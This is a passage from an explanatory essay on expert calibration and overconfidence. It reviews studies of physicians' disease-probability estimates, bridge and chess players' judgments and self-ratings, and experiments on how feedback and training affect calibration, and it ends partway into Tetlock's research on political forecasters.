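|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before x-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 85% |
| After positive x-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| After negative x-ray | 10–19% | 60% | 50% |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 2% |
| After positive mammogram | 3–9% | 60% | 50% |
| After negative mammogram | under 0.05% | 5% | 1% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 5% |
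| After positive stress test | 2–11% | 75% | 60% |
| After negative stress test | 0.4–2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary infection, before culture | 0–1% | 25% | 20% |
| After positive culture | 0–8.3% | 77.5% | 90% |
| After negative culture | 0–0.11% | 5% | 5% |

The median attending was closer to the evidence than the median resident on seven of the twelve estimates, equal on three and further away on two. Attendings did worse at estimating pneumonia before the x-ray and urinary infection after a positive culture. Residents had typically been in practice for a year and a half and everyone else for eleven years, but the extra years seem to have made only a small difference compared with the size of the errors.

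The errors also arose in different ways. For pneumonia, most doctors overestimated the probability before they saw the x-ray. To separate this initial estimate from the update after the x-ray, Morgan and colleagues used odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A test result multiplies the odds by a number called the likelihood ratio. A doctor who goes from 80% to 95% after a positive x-ray has moved from odds of 4 to odds of 19, a ratio of 4.75. According to the evidence, the ratio should be about 2.6, but she would still have ended at 91% if she had used it. If she had started at a more realistic one in three and kept her exaggerated ratio, she would have ended at 70%, not far above the correct range.

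Attendings estimated the chance of heart disease fairly accurately before a stress test but raised their estimates far too much after a positive result. Their median estimate before the test was 5%, slightly higher than the evidence supports. The correct likelihood ratio for a positive result is between 2 and 2.7, which would raise a 5% chance to 12% at most, but their median estimate after a positive result was 60%. Morgan and colleagues think that published calculators for estimating the risk of heart disease before a test may have improved doctors' knowledge, although the practitioners could not consult these or similar aids during the survey.

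Some of these errors may be smaller than they look. The patients were imaginary, so the panel took its answers from the medical literature rather than from actual outcomes. The urinary question described a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Under current definitions, bacteria in the urine without symptoms do not count as an infection. A doctor using the older, broader definition could reasonably say that a positive culture made infection very likely. The St. Louis forecasters may have been similarly confused about which kind of rain probability they were giving. Many of the practitioners also worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker.

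One question avoided these difficulties because it didn't involve a patient. It described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, then asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Among 1,000 people, one will have the disease and test positive, and about 50 healthy people will also test positive, so the chance is about one in 51, or 2%. The median answer was 95% among both residents and attendings. Doctors rarely get feedback that would expose this mistake, since they would have to follow many patients with positive results and count how many turned out to be healthy. One participant told the researchers that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine", so some doctors may not think in these terms at all.

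### Whether overestimating is a sensible precaution

Many doctors would defend at least some of these overestimates. A missed pneumonia can kill, while an unnecessary x-ray does little harm, so it may be wise to overestimate the chance of disease. David Larson, a radiologist who chairs a quality and safety commission at the American College of Radiology, suggested in AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* that clinicians might estimate probabilities on the high side and then recalibrate when they decide what to do.

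Unequal costs are a good reason to act on a small probability. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. If the chance of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when

pB > (1−p)H

which is the same as p > H/(B+H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat any patient whose chance of disease is above 10%. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* reports that many physicians would start blood-thinning drugs if they thought a patient had as little as a 5% to 10% chance of a clot in the lungs. These physicians do not need to persuade themselves that the clot is likely. They can think it probably isn't there and treat anyway.

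A doctor who also raises her estimate of the chance of disease counts the harm of a missed diagnosis twice. Suppose her threshold for treatment is 10% and she estimates a patient's chance at 12% when it is really 4%. She will treat him, although by her own weighing of benefit and harm she should not.

Physicians sometimes put their caution into the decision instead of the probability estimate. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, doctors rated the probability of appendicitis as low in 318 cases, but investigated 97 of these and started treatment in another 27. For sore throats, they rated the probability of disease as low in 200 cases, investigated 14 and treated none. They were much more cautious about appendicitis, the more dangerous disease, which fits the argument that doctors should be more cautious when a missed diagnosis would do more harm.

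The doctors rated 57% of the appendicitis cases as low probability, when only 33% were. They rated 44% of the sore-throat cases as high probability, when only 34% were. Assuming the same cut-offs between low, medium and high applied to the ratings and the true probabilities, the doctors underestimated the disease that is more dangerous to miss and overestimated the milder one. If they had inflated their estimates to guard against missing a serious illness, they should have overestimated appendicitis instead.

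Caution is also a poor explanation for the answers about the imaginary disease. A wrong answer could not harm anyone, yet the practitioners still overestimated by a factor of almost 50. They seem to have misunderstood what the test result meant. Fear could still be an additional influence when the patient is real. A doctor who dreads missing a cancer may find signs of it more convincing than they should be, which would be motivated reasoning. Morgan and colleagues could not detect this because they did not vary what the practitioners had at stake.

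The argument that one kind of error can be worse than the other works better for some other kinds of medical prediction. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* examines how physicians turn their beliefs about a patient's survival into a single best forecast. A doctor may think that a patient could live anywhere from two months to a year. The figure she should give depends partly on whether it would be worse to guess too long or too short, so her forecasts can be wrong on average even if her beliefs are not. This reasoning doesn't apply when she is asked for a probability, because that is a request for the belief itself.

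Morgan and colleagues did ask about treatment decisions, although Larson also objected that they had not. After a positive stress test, 78% of practitioners would treat the patient for heart disease, even though the chance that she had it was 11% or less, based on the evidence. After a negative chest x-ray, 73% would still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia. Prescribing the antibiotics may be defensible, since the chance of pneumonia was still 10% to 19%, and Morgan and colleagues accept that antibiotics are often appropriate when an infection is only moderately likely. But neither figure suggests that doctors correct for their overestimates when they decide on treatment.

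Leaving the correction to each doctor would be unreliable in any case. Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues found that most physicians acted as if they had a threshold for pneumonia, treating patients above it as having the disease and those below it as not having it, but the thresholds differed widely. Estimates also varied in a survey described in a UCSF course text. Clinicians who read the same account of a 58-year-old woman with chest pain put her chance of active coronary artery disease anywhere from 1% to 99%.

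Patients also use these numbers. A woman with a positive mammogram may have to decide whether to have a biopsy, and her doctor's estimate may affect how frightened she is while she waits for it. A doctor who gives the median attending's answer will tell her she has a 50% chance of cancer, when the chance is between 3% and 9% based on the evidence. She may weigh the risks differently from her doctor, but she cannot do so properly if the doctor has already raised the estimate out of caution.

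## Bridge and chess players, whose mistakes are punished at the table

A bridge player who overestimates her cards finds out within minutes and loses points, while a doctor who overestimates the chance of pneumonia may never learn of the mistake. Bridge and chess both offer the informative cues and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, and players usually care more about the result than rain forecasters do.

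In bridge, two pairs of partners compete for 13 tricks. A trick is a round in which each player lays down a card and the best card wins. Before play, the pairs bid in an auction, and each bid is a promise to win a certain number of tricks. The highest bid becomes the contract, and the pair that made it loses points if it wins fewer tricks than it promised.

Good bidding therefore depends on judging probabilities. Suppose a pair is sure of nine tricks with spades as trumps and unsure of a tenth. In standard scoring, at the lower of the game's two levels of stakes, a pair that promises nine tricks earns 140 points for taking nine and 170 for taking ten. A pair that promises ten earns 420 points for taking ten and loses 50 for taking nine. The higher bid therefore scores 250 points more than the lower one if the pair takes the tenth trick and 190 points less if it doesn't. If p is the chance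 of taking the tenth trick, the pair should bid higher when 250p > 190(1−p), or when p is above 43%. The reasoning is the same as for the doctor's treatment threshold, but a bridge pair that keeps estimating the chance at 55% when it is 35% will see its score suffer.

### Experts and amateurs judging contracts

The weather studies had no beginners to compare with the professionals. Keren (1987), in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, compared expert and amateur players by asking them how likely a contract was to be made.

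| | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 28 |
| Judgments | 448 | 672 |
| Average overconfidence | −0.046 | +0.107 |
| How often they claimed certainty | 2.5% | over 29% |
| How often they were right when certain | 100% | 78% |

On average, the experts' probabilities were almost five percentage points too low and the amateurs' almost eleven too high. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the experts may still have been poorly calibrated at some levels of confidence.

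The experts were right every time they claimed certainty, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they did so in only about 11 of 448 judgments (2.5%). Players who were right 78% of the time would still have about one chance in fifteen of getting all 11 right. How rarely the experts claimed certainty is more informative. The amateurs claimed it about 195 times and were wrong in roughly 43 of those cases, which accounts for about three-fifths of their overconfidence. If they had said 78% every time they felt certain, their probabilities would have been only about four points too high on average.

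Keren compared different players, though, rather than following the same ones as they improved. People who start out well calibrated may be more likely to become experts, because bidding rewards good probability judgment. His overall averages also can't show whether players overestimated the chance of the result they wanted. One pair hopes the contract will succeed and the other hopes it will fail, so a test for motivated reasoning would have to compare the two pairs' judgments of the same contract.

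### Learning from one hand about the next

Keren thought that good calibration also required cases to be related, so that people could learn something from one case about the next. General-knowledge questions don't meet this condition, even when feedback is immediate. A student who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then learns that it is Canberra, has learned little about how sure to be of the boiling point of alcohol. This would explain why weather forecasters, despite all their practice, did no better than students on such questions.

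Bridge hands are closely related because every deal uses the same 52 cards. If the two opponents hold five trumps between them, the trumps will split three-two 68% of the time, four-one 28%, and five-none 4%. A player who counts on a three-two split will meet the worse splits again and again, in hands that otherwise look different.

Bridge clubs and tournaments usually play duplicate, a form of the game that gives even better feedback. Several tables play the same deals, so a pair that failed to make ten tricks can check whether others managed it with the same cards. A doctor who gives an antibiotic can't find out whether that patient would have recovered without it.

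Experience with related cases is not enough on its own to make experts accurate. Physicians overestimated how likely pneumonia was even though patients with coughs have much in common. It is also hard to tell in advance which cases are related closely enough. Predicting rain at one gauge seems nearly the same as predicting rain anywhere in St. Louis, but forecasters there were good at only one of the two.

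### Looking for the flaw in one's own plan

Keren recorded how sure bridge players were, but researchers can't tell from a confidence rating how a player arrived at it. Chess players can say aloud the moves they are considering, so researchers can see whether they look for reasons a plan might fail.

People often don't test their ideas with cases that could prove them wrong. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, people have to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 by proposing other sets of three and hearing whether each one fits. The rule is that the numbers go up. Many people suspect a narrower rule, such as ascending even numbers, and propose 10-12-14. This fits both their idea and the real rule, so they grow more confident and announce the wrong answer. Trying 3-5-7 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not theirs.

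A chess player who tests her plans in this way will soon lose, because her opponent is looking for the move that wrecks them. In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) therefore expected masters to be better than weaker players at finding such moves. They tested 20 members of the Irish Chess Union and compared five masters, including a grandmaster, with five players chosen at random from the weaker half, whom they called experienced novices. The weaker half had an average rating of 1509, on a scale where 1500 is about average for rated players and grandmasters are above 2500.

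Each player had three minutes to choose a move in each of three unfamiliar positions from real games. The positions were roughly equal for both sides, so neither player had an obvious win. Afterwards, the experimenter read back every sequence of moves the player had considered and asked whether it would turn out well, badly or neither. A strong chess program, Fritz 8, then judged where the same sequences led. Only about half of them were complete enough for the program to judge. These are the average numbers per player over the three positions:

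| Player's judgment compared with the program's | Masters | Weaker players |
|---|---|---|
| Player and program agreed | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Both thought the sequence was bad | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Player was too optimistic | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Player thought it good, program thought it bad | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Player was too pessimistic | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Cowley and Byrne count a sequence as falsification when the player and the program both rated it as bad. Masters averaged 3.2 of these and weaker players 1.2. Cowley and Byrne count a sequence as confirmation bias when the player rated it as good but the program rated it as bad. Weaker players did this somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

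Even the difference in falsification is based on ten people. Cowley and Byrne used a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would not have reached the usual threshold for significance. A master may also notice that a line loses either because she looked for the refutation or because she sees more in any position, and their measure doesn't separate the two. The largest gap in the table is in plain agreement with the program, which suggests that much of the masters' advantage was greater accuracy overall.

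Both groups were too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, the masters by about two to one. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could oversight. If a player overlooks her opponent's best reply, her position will seem better than it is. She would need to overlook her own best moves to make the opposite mistake, and those are the moves she is trying hardest to find.

### A good move that hides a better one

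Masters can still be one-sided in ways their opponents never punish. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The same long method solved the first five. The next two also had a much shorter solution, but more than 80% of people kept using the long one. Then 64% failed a puzzle that only the short method could solve. In a later group that had skipped the first five puzzles, only 5% failed it. Psychologists call this sticking with a familiar method the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

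Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in 34 strong chess players. They showed each player a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the quickest checkmate. One solution was smothered mate, a famous trick in which a player gives up the queen so that the enemy king is trapped by its own pieces. Players learn it early, and here it took five moves. The other solution was less familiar and took three.

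Players who missed the shorter mate then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. The researchers also gave this second position to 24 weaker players to find out how hard the three-move mate was on its own.

| Level | Average rating | Found it with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
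| International master | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

Every strong player could find the three-move mate once the familiar smothered mate was removed from the position. While the smothered mate was available, none of the 11 candidate masters found the three-move mate, which put them level with the average players in Class C. Masters did about as well as Class B players, and international masters about as well as Class A players. The familiar solution had lowered each group's performance by roughly 600 rating points, or three standard deviations of playing strength.

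These percentages come from small groups and a single problem. All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, but the curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to all their strong players gives a typical grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding it. But other chess problems show the same blocking effect. In an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that Bilalić and colleagues review, players chose the best solution only 11% of the time when a more familiar one was available. When a change to one piece ruled out the familiar solution, 69% of players found the best one.

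The players in the smothered-mate experiment all saw smothered mate first and then searched for something shorter. Those who missed the shorter mate did not stop looking too soon, since they searched for about as long as those who found it, between seven and ten seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, later tracked expert players' eyes and found that they kept looking at parts of the board that mattered to their first idea, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives. Kunda's reasoners were also unaware that their searches were one-sided, but a wish had steered those searches. The chess players had been asked for the shortest mate and had no reason to prefer the longer one.

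Other strong players greatly underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 of them and asked what percentage of players at each level would find the shorter one. They predicted 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters. The actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. Seeing the shorter solution probably made it seem easier to find than it was.

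Playing more games won't necessarily correct this. A player who delivers smothered mate wins, and nobody at the board points out that she could have won two moves earlier. Opponents punish blunders, and strong players do avoid the familiar move when it is a blunder, even in experiments designed to make it tempting. The feedback is selective because players learn about their bad moves but seldom about good moves that could have been better. A chess program can fill this gap by showing the faster win after the game.

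The effect does not mean that knowledge made these players worse. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the two-solution position to some players below candidate master, and all of them missed the shorter mate. Within the strong group, success rose steadily with rating. Players apparently need much more knowledge to look past the familiar solution than to find it.

### What players think of their own ratings

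Players judge their own skill as well as positions and contracts. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* separates three kinds of overconfidence. People can overestimate their own performance, rank themselves too high among others, or be too sure that a belief is right. The paper cites Keren's bridge study and work by Murphy and Winkler to argue that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce all three.

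Chess ratings are a good test of this claim. The system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts a player's score from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If the ratings are equal, D is zero and E is 0.5. A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.76. After a game, the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is her actual score and K sets how fast ratings change. The International Chess Federation uses a K of 20 for most established players, so a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains ten points and the opponent loses ten. Anyone can look up a player's rating, which is a running summary of past results, much like the performance feedback that the Dutch weather forecasters received.

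Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries. They were between 5 and 88 years old and had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. On average they put their true ability 89 points above their ratings. According to the formula, a player who really was 89 points better than her opponent would have an expected score of

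1 / (1 + 10^(−89/400)) ≈ 0.625

She would score 6.25 points out of ten and her opponent 3.75, a ratio of about five to three. Heck and colleagues describe the expected advantage as nearly two to one, although a full two to one would take a rating gap of about 120 points. The players' predictions were similar. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that average-rated players expected to win six games out of ten against someone with the same rating, and weaker players expected to win more, though two opponents can't both win more than half their games against each other.

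Some players deserve a higher rating, especially children improving faster than their ratings. But an underrated player's rating soon starts to rise. If she is 89 points better than her rating and plays opponents with the same rating, she will beat her expected score by 0.125 per game. With a K of 20, she gains about 2.5 points a game at first, and the gap should halve within about 25 games. A year later, however, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve.

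This is a strict test. Players who said their rating should be 100 points higher and then gained 80 still failed it, and people who rarely play can't gain much in a year. But about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, roughly four times as many as thought it was too high. If players were simply unsure of their strength, the two groups should have been closer in size. The survey was anonymous, so players had little reason to boast.

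Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated players were calibrated. Chance could produce some of this pattern, since a player on a losing streak may be right to think she is better than her rating, and a winning streak can push a rating too high. But such luck should roughly cancel out over thousands of players, so it can't easily explain an average gap of 89 points.

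Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) found a similar pattern in predictions about particular tournaments. Chess players expected to finish higher than they did, and stronger players made better forecasts. Poker players also overestimated how well they would do, and apart from this bias, their forecasts were no better than random guesses. Luck plays a larger part in poker, and poker players know less about how good their opponents are.

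In *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* (Association for Psychological Science), Heck suggests that overconfidence may be a universal or core part of human psychology. The top-rated players in his own survey are an exception, but the survey can't show whether they became realistic as they improved or whether realistic players are more likely to reach the top because they know which parts of their game need work.

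### What a player loses points for

The obvious difference is that Keren's experts judged their chances in a particular hand, while the overconfident chess players judged their own ability. A bridge pair that overestimates its chances in the auction bids too high and loses points for that mistake. A chess player who believes she is underrated loses rating points for bad moves, not for the belief, and she can blame each loss on tiredness, a strong opponent or one careless slip. These excuses become implausible over many games, but nobody makes her consider them together. She also wants to be good at chess, whereas the Dutch forecasters, who improved after seeing their records, had no such stake in how windy it was.

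The players' strength also matters, which complicates this explanation. In both games, the strong players were close to calibrated and the weaker ones were not. Keren's amateurs were overconfident about contracts, even though they lost points whenever they bid too high. The rules of chess did not reward players for judging their own strength accurately, yet the top-rated players did so. Feedback at the table can apparently calibrate bridge players' judgments of contracts if they learn enough from it to become experts. It does much less for other players, and most of the weaker chess players still overrated their own play after years of published ratings.

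An accurate self-image also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. *Unskilled and optimistic* studied bridge players who got feedback after every session and had a realistic idea of how they compared with the others in the room. They still predicted better results for their next session than they achieved.

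## Experiments on which kind of feedback improves calibration

The Dutch forecasters in Zierikzee became better calibrated after seeing their own record, but by then they had also practiced for a year. In a laboratory, researchers can separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. They can also give people one kind of information at a time: outcome feedback on each case, performance feedback on their whole record, or instruction in the subject (for example, that a high fever makes pneumonia more likely).

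### One look at the record

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. For each question, people chose between two answers and said how likely they were to be right. After every session, they went over a graph of their calibration with a researcher. They never learned the answers to individual questions, so they received performance feedback but no outcome feedback.

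Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report in *Reasons for Confidence* that training reduced the average overconfidence of 12 trainees from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0, and that almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

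In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people forecast 55 college football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. One group got only the results. The others got a summary of their calibration, their resolution or their "covariance". Covariance comes from another way of splitting the Brier score and includes how much higher a person's probabilities were when the event happened than when it didn't.

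Only the calibration summary clearly helped. It improved calibration and reduced people's tendency to give probabilities that were too high, and both changes came in a single step between the second and third sessions. Results alone had very little effect, and the resolution and covariance summaries did little more. This makes sense for resolution, because telling someone that she is bad at distinguishing winners from losers doesn't teach her anything about football.

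Niu and Harvey (2022) point out in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* that no group went without feedback, so practice alone might explain why people who saw only results became less overconfident. Those people's calibration also got worse.

Outcome feedback looked more useful in a study of share prices. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, Onkal and Muradoğlu (1995) asked 68 business students to forecast 34 Istanbul stocks for four weeks. By the last week, calibration had improved even among students who saw only the closing prices. But some of the improvement probably came from the market, because someone who gave every price range the same probability would also have been better calibrated in the last week than in the first. On a version of the Brier score for several possible outcomes, where lower is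 better, that forecaster would have scored 0.833 in the last week. Students who had seen their own record scored 0.818, and the other two groups scored 0.88 and 0.89.

### A graph or a lecture

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared feedback on a person's record with instruction in the subject, using the same task for both. The participants were 84 psychology students who knew little about art history. For each slide of a painting or sculpture, they saw two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance, and gave the probability that the work came from the later one. They judged 100 slides before training and another 100 afterwards. Half of each set were hard and half were easy. In an earlier test, an average of about 60% of students had chosen the right period for the hard slides and about 80% for the easy ones.

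All the students first heard a short explanation of calibration. Stone and Opel then assigned them at random to three groups:

- 29 students each saw a graph of their own calibration on the first 100 slides. An experimenter explained it for a few minutes, with particular advice to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate.
- 30 students heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, took notes and answered a group quiz on 20 slides they had already seen.
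- 25 students did an unrelated task.

| Group and slides | Correct, before → after | Overconfidence in points | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record, hard | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Own record, easy | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Lecture, hard | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Lecture, easy | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| No training, hard | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
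| No training, easy | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Students who saw their record became less overconfident but no better at telling the periods apart. The lecture improved resolution, which Stone and Opel call discrimination, but raised overconfidence on the easy slides from 4 points to 11. This is direct evidence that knowledge without a scored record can increase overconfidence.

On the hard slides, though, resolution rose far more after the lecture than it did without training, while overconfidence barely changed. On the easy slides, overconfidence rose sharply after the lecture, but resolution improved almost as much among students who had done the unrelated task.

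The students' average confidence, calculated by adding overconfidence to accuracy, rose after the lecture by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones. Their accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides but only 7 on the easy ones. The students seem to have gained about the same amount of confidence on both kinds of slides, although the lecture had taught them much more about the hard ones.

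Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer's clear-cut rules led students to expect to get nearly everything right. In an earlier experiment they cite, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to tell American from European handwriting. Those trainees had to find their own rules by studying samples, and they ended up less overconfident than untrained people. The art students' mistake was also reasonable, because they knew they had learned something but nobody had shown them how much.

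The lecture still improved overall accuracy more than showing students their record did. On the hard slides, the average Brier score fell from 0.287 to 0.233 after the lecture and from 0.293 to 0.259 among students who saw their record. The $20 prizes rewarded overall accuracy, and no student had any reason to hope that a statue was medieval, so the experiment is about overconfidence, not motivated reasoning.

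### When the outcomes are enough

Niu and Harvey tested outcome feedback against no feedback. For each of a series of unnamed countries, their 87 participants saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's figure and said how likely their forecast was to be within 20% of the truth. About half learned the actual figure after each of the first ten countries. Nobody received feedback on the next ten.

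Both groups overestimated inflation, by an average of 0.38 percentage points without feedback and 0.22 with it. Yet the average size of their errors was the same, 0.88 points. People who received feedback were less biased, but their forecasts were more erratic, which cancelled the gain. Niu and Harvey think that seeing the real figures made inflation look more volatile than people had assumed, so people put more ups and downs into their forecasts. Forecasts closer to the trend would have been more accurate.

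Feedback did reduce overconfidence. People who received it were overconfident by 24 points, and those who did not were overconfident by 33. The gap was widest in the second half, because people without feedback grew more confident with practice and people with feedback did not. Since the difference remained after the feedback stopped, Niu and Harvey conclude that people had learned something and were not just trying harder.

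Outcome feedback helped Benson and Önkal's football forecasters much less. Keren's idea that cases must be related doesn't explain this, because football games are related too. Stone and Opel suggest that outcomes help when they show people how well they are doing overall. In one experiment they review, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. In another, Stankov and Crawford found that people became more overconfident after outcome feedback on a vocabulary test, presumably because they felt they were doing well.

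If Stone and Opel are right, seeing outcomes can replace a written record when people can keep score in their heads. The inflation forecasters probably could, because their forecasts fell within 20% of the truth only about a quarter of the time, which is hard to overlook in ten forecasts. Keeping score over 55 football games, each with its own probability, is much harder.

### Better judgment or lower numbers

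Someone who sees that she is overconfident might learn which of her answers are shaky. She might also simply subtract ten points from every probability. The Brier decomposition can tell these apart. Suppose she answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, with half her answers at one level of confidence and half at another:

| | Confidence, and how often she is right | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
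|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70%, right 60%; 90%, right 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Subtracts ten points | 60%, right 60%; 80%, right 80% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Learns which answers are shaky | 50%, right 50%; 90%, right 90% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Subtracting ten points from her stated confidence changes only her miscalibration, as when the clerk relabelled the rain forecasts. Learning which answers are less likely to be right improves her resolution, even though she gets no more of them right. If she also learned more about the subject, she would normally get a larger share of answers right.

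Subtracting ten points works only while the questions stay equally hard. If the next quiz is easier, and the two groups of answers are right 75% and 95% of the time, her new figures of 60% and 80% are both 15 points too low, for a miscalibration of 0.0225. Her old figures would have been only five points too low, for a miscalibration of 0.0025. A second test is therefore to change the difficulty and see whether her confidence changes with it.

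On the first test, most of the training seems to have just lowered the numbers people gave. Calibration feedback did not improve resolution in Stone and Opel's experiment, and they note that it did not in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's or Benson and Önkal's either. Stone and Opel's students who got this feedback had mostly learned to stop saying 0% and 100%, the answers that the other two groups used most. Any particular probability they gave was only slightly better calibrated than the same probability from the other groups.

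In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) applied the second test to 15 of their trainees, three months to a year after training. The trainees were still better calibrated overall than 12 untrained people. But from hard questions to easy ones, their confidence rose only 30% as much as their accuracy, compared with 37% for the untrained group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the trainees had been lucky to get a test about as difficult as the ones they had trained on.

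They also tested eight people who had worked on calibration research, including themselves. The experts' confidence followed difficulty better, rising 60% as much as their accuracy. But they were underconfident by seven points on average, apparently because they were determined not to be overconfident.

Professional analysts overcorrected too. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. When the analysts gave ranges that should have contained a city's population 90% of the time, they were overconfident before the course and much better calibrated after it. On true-or-false questions about city populations, they started out underconfident and became more so. The course would have looked like a clear success if the study had tested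 only ranges. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The study had no untrained comparison group, but it is hard to explain the opposite results on the two tasks as better self-knowledge.

A person's calibration record can also be misleading, even when their judgments are reasonable. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people who can't see outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar questions only if they regard the questions as independent. Suppose an art student thinks there is a 70% chance that paintings with gold backgrounds are always medieval and a 30% chance that they never are. She gives each of 40 such paintings a 70% chance of being medieval. Either all 40 are medieval or none are, so she will look poorly calibrated even if 70% was a reasonable judgment. Kadane and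 Lichtenstein concluded that training people to be calibrated might be misplaced effort.

Some trainees do seem to learn more than just to state lower confidence. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004) had people give ranges for the next values in a series. Their calibration improved after feedback mainly because they learned to judge how noisy each series was, not simply because they gave extremely wide ranges. They could see the noise in the data, whereas general-knowledge questions offer no comparable cue to how wrong an answer might be.

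Koriat and colleagues note that the improvement in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees did not carry over to questions in the same format with different content. This also counts against the simplest explanation, that the trainees had learned only to subtract ten points from their confidence, because they could have done that on any subject. Koriat and colleagues suspected that overconfidence came partly from the way people justify an answer once they have chosen it, which is a form of rationalization even when they don't care which answer is true.

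To test this, Koriat and colleagues asked people to list reasons for and against both answers before choosing one. Average overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, about as large an improvement as the training had produced, although nobody received any feedback. In a second experiment, people chose an answer, wrote down a reason, and then gave their confidence. Calibration improved when they wrote a reason against their choice, but not when they wrote one in favour. When they wrote one of each, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for a reason against their own answer, because those 11 had written mostly reasons in favour of it.

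## Political experts before and after forecasts were scored

Some of Koriat's participants could hardly give a reason against their own answer, even on general-knowledge questions they had no stake in. Political experts have far more invested in their answers, and many have defended the same worldview for years in print and on television. Few of them say exactly what will happen, by when and with what probability, so they rarely get a clear result to compare with their views.

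In the 1980s Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began asking experts for predictions, and in 2005 he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with him, 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism made more than 82,000 predictions over about 20 years. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, puts the number at about 28,000. The figures probably differ because each question had three possible answers, and the larger figure counts the probability an expert gave for each answer as a separate prediction.

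Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes typical questions, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election. Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of work in their field. They barely beat the "chimp" strategy of giving each of the three answers a one-third chance. They lost narrowly to a simple rule of predicting that recent trends would continue, and by a wide margin to proper statistical models. They did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that popular accounts of the book usually leave out.

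Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which made random guessing do better compared with the experts. Experts got no credit for knowing, for example, that an economy will not grow by a million per cent.

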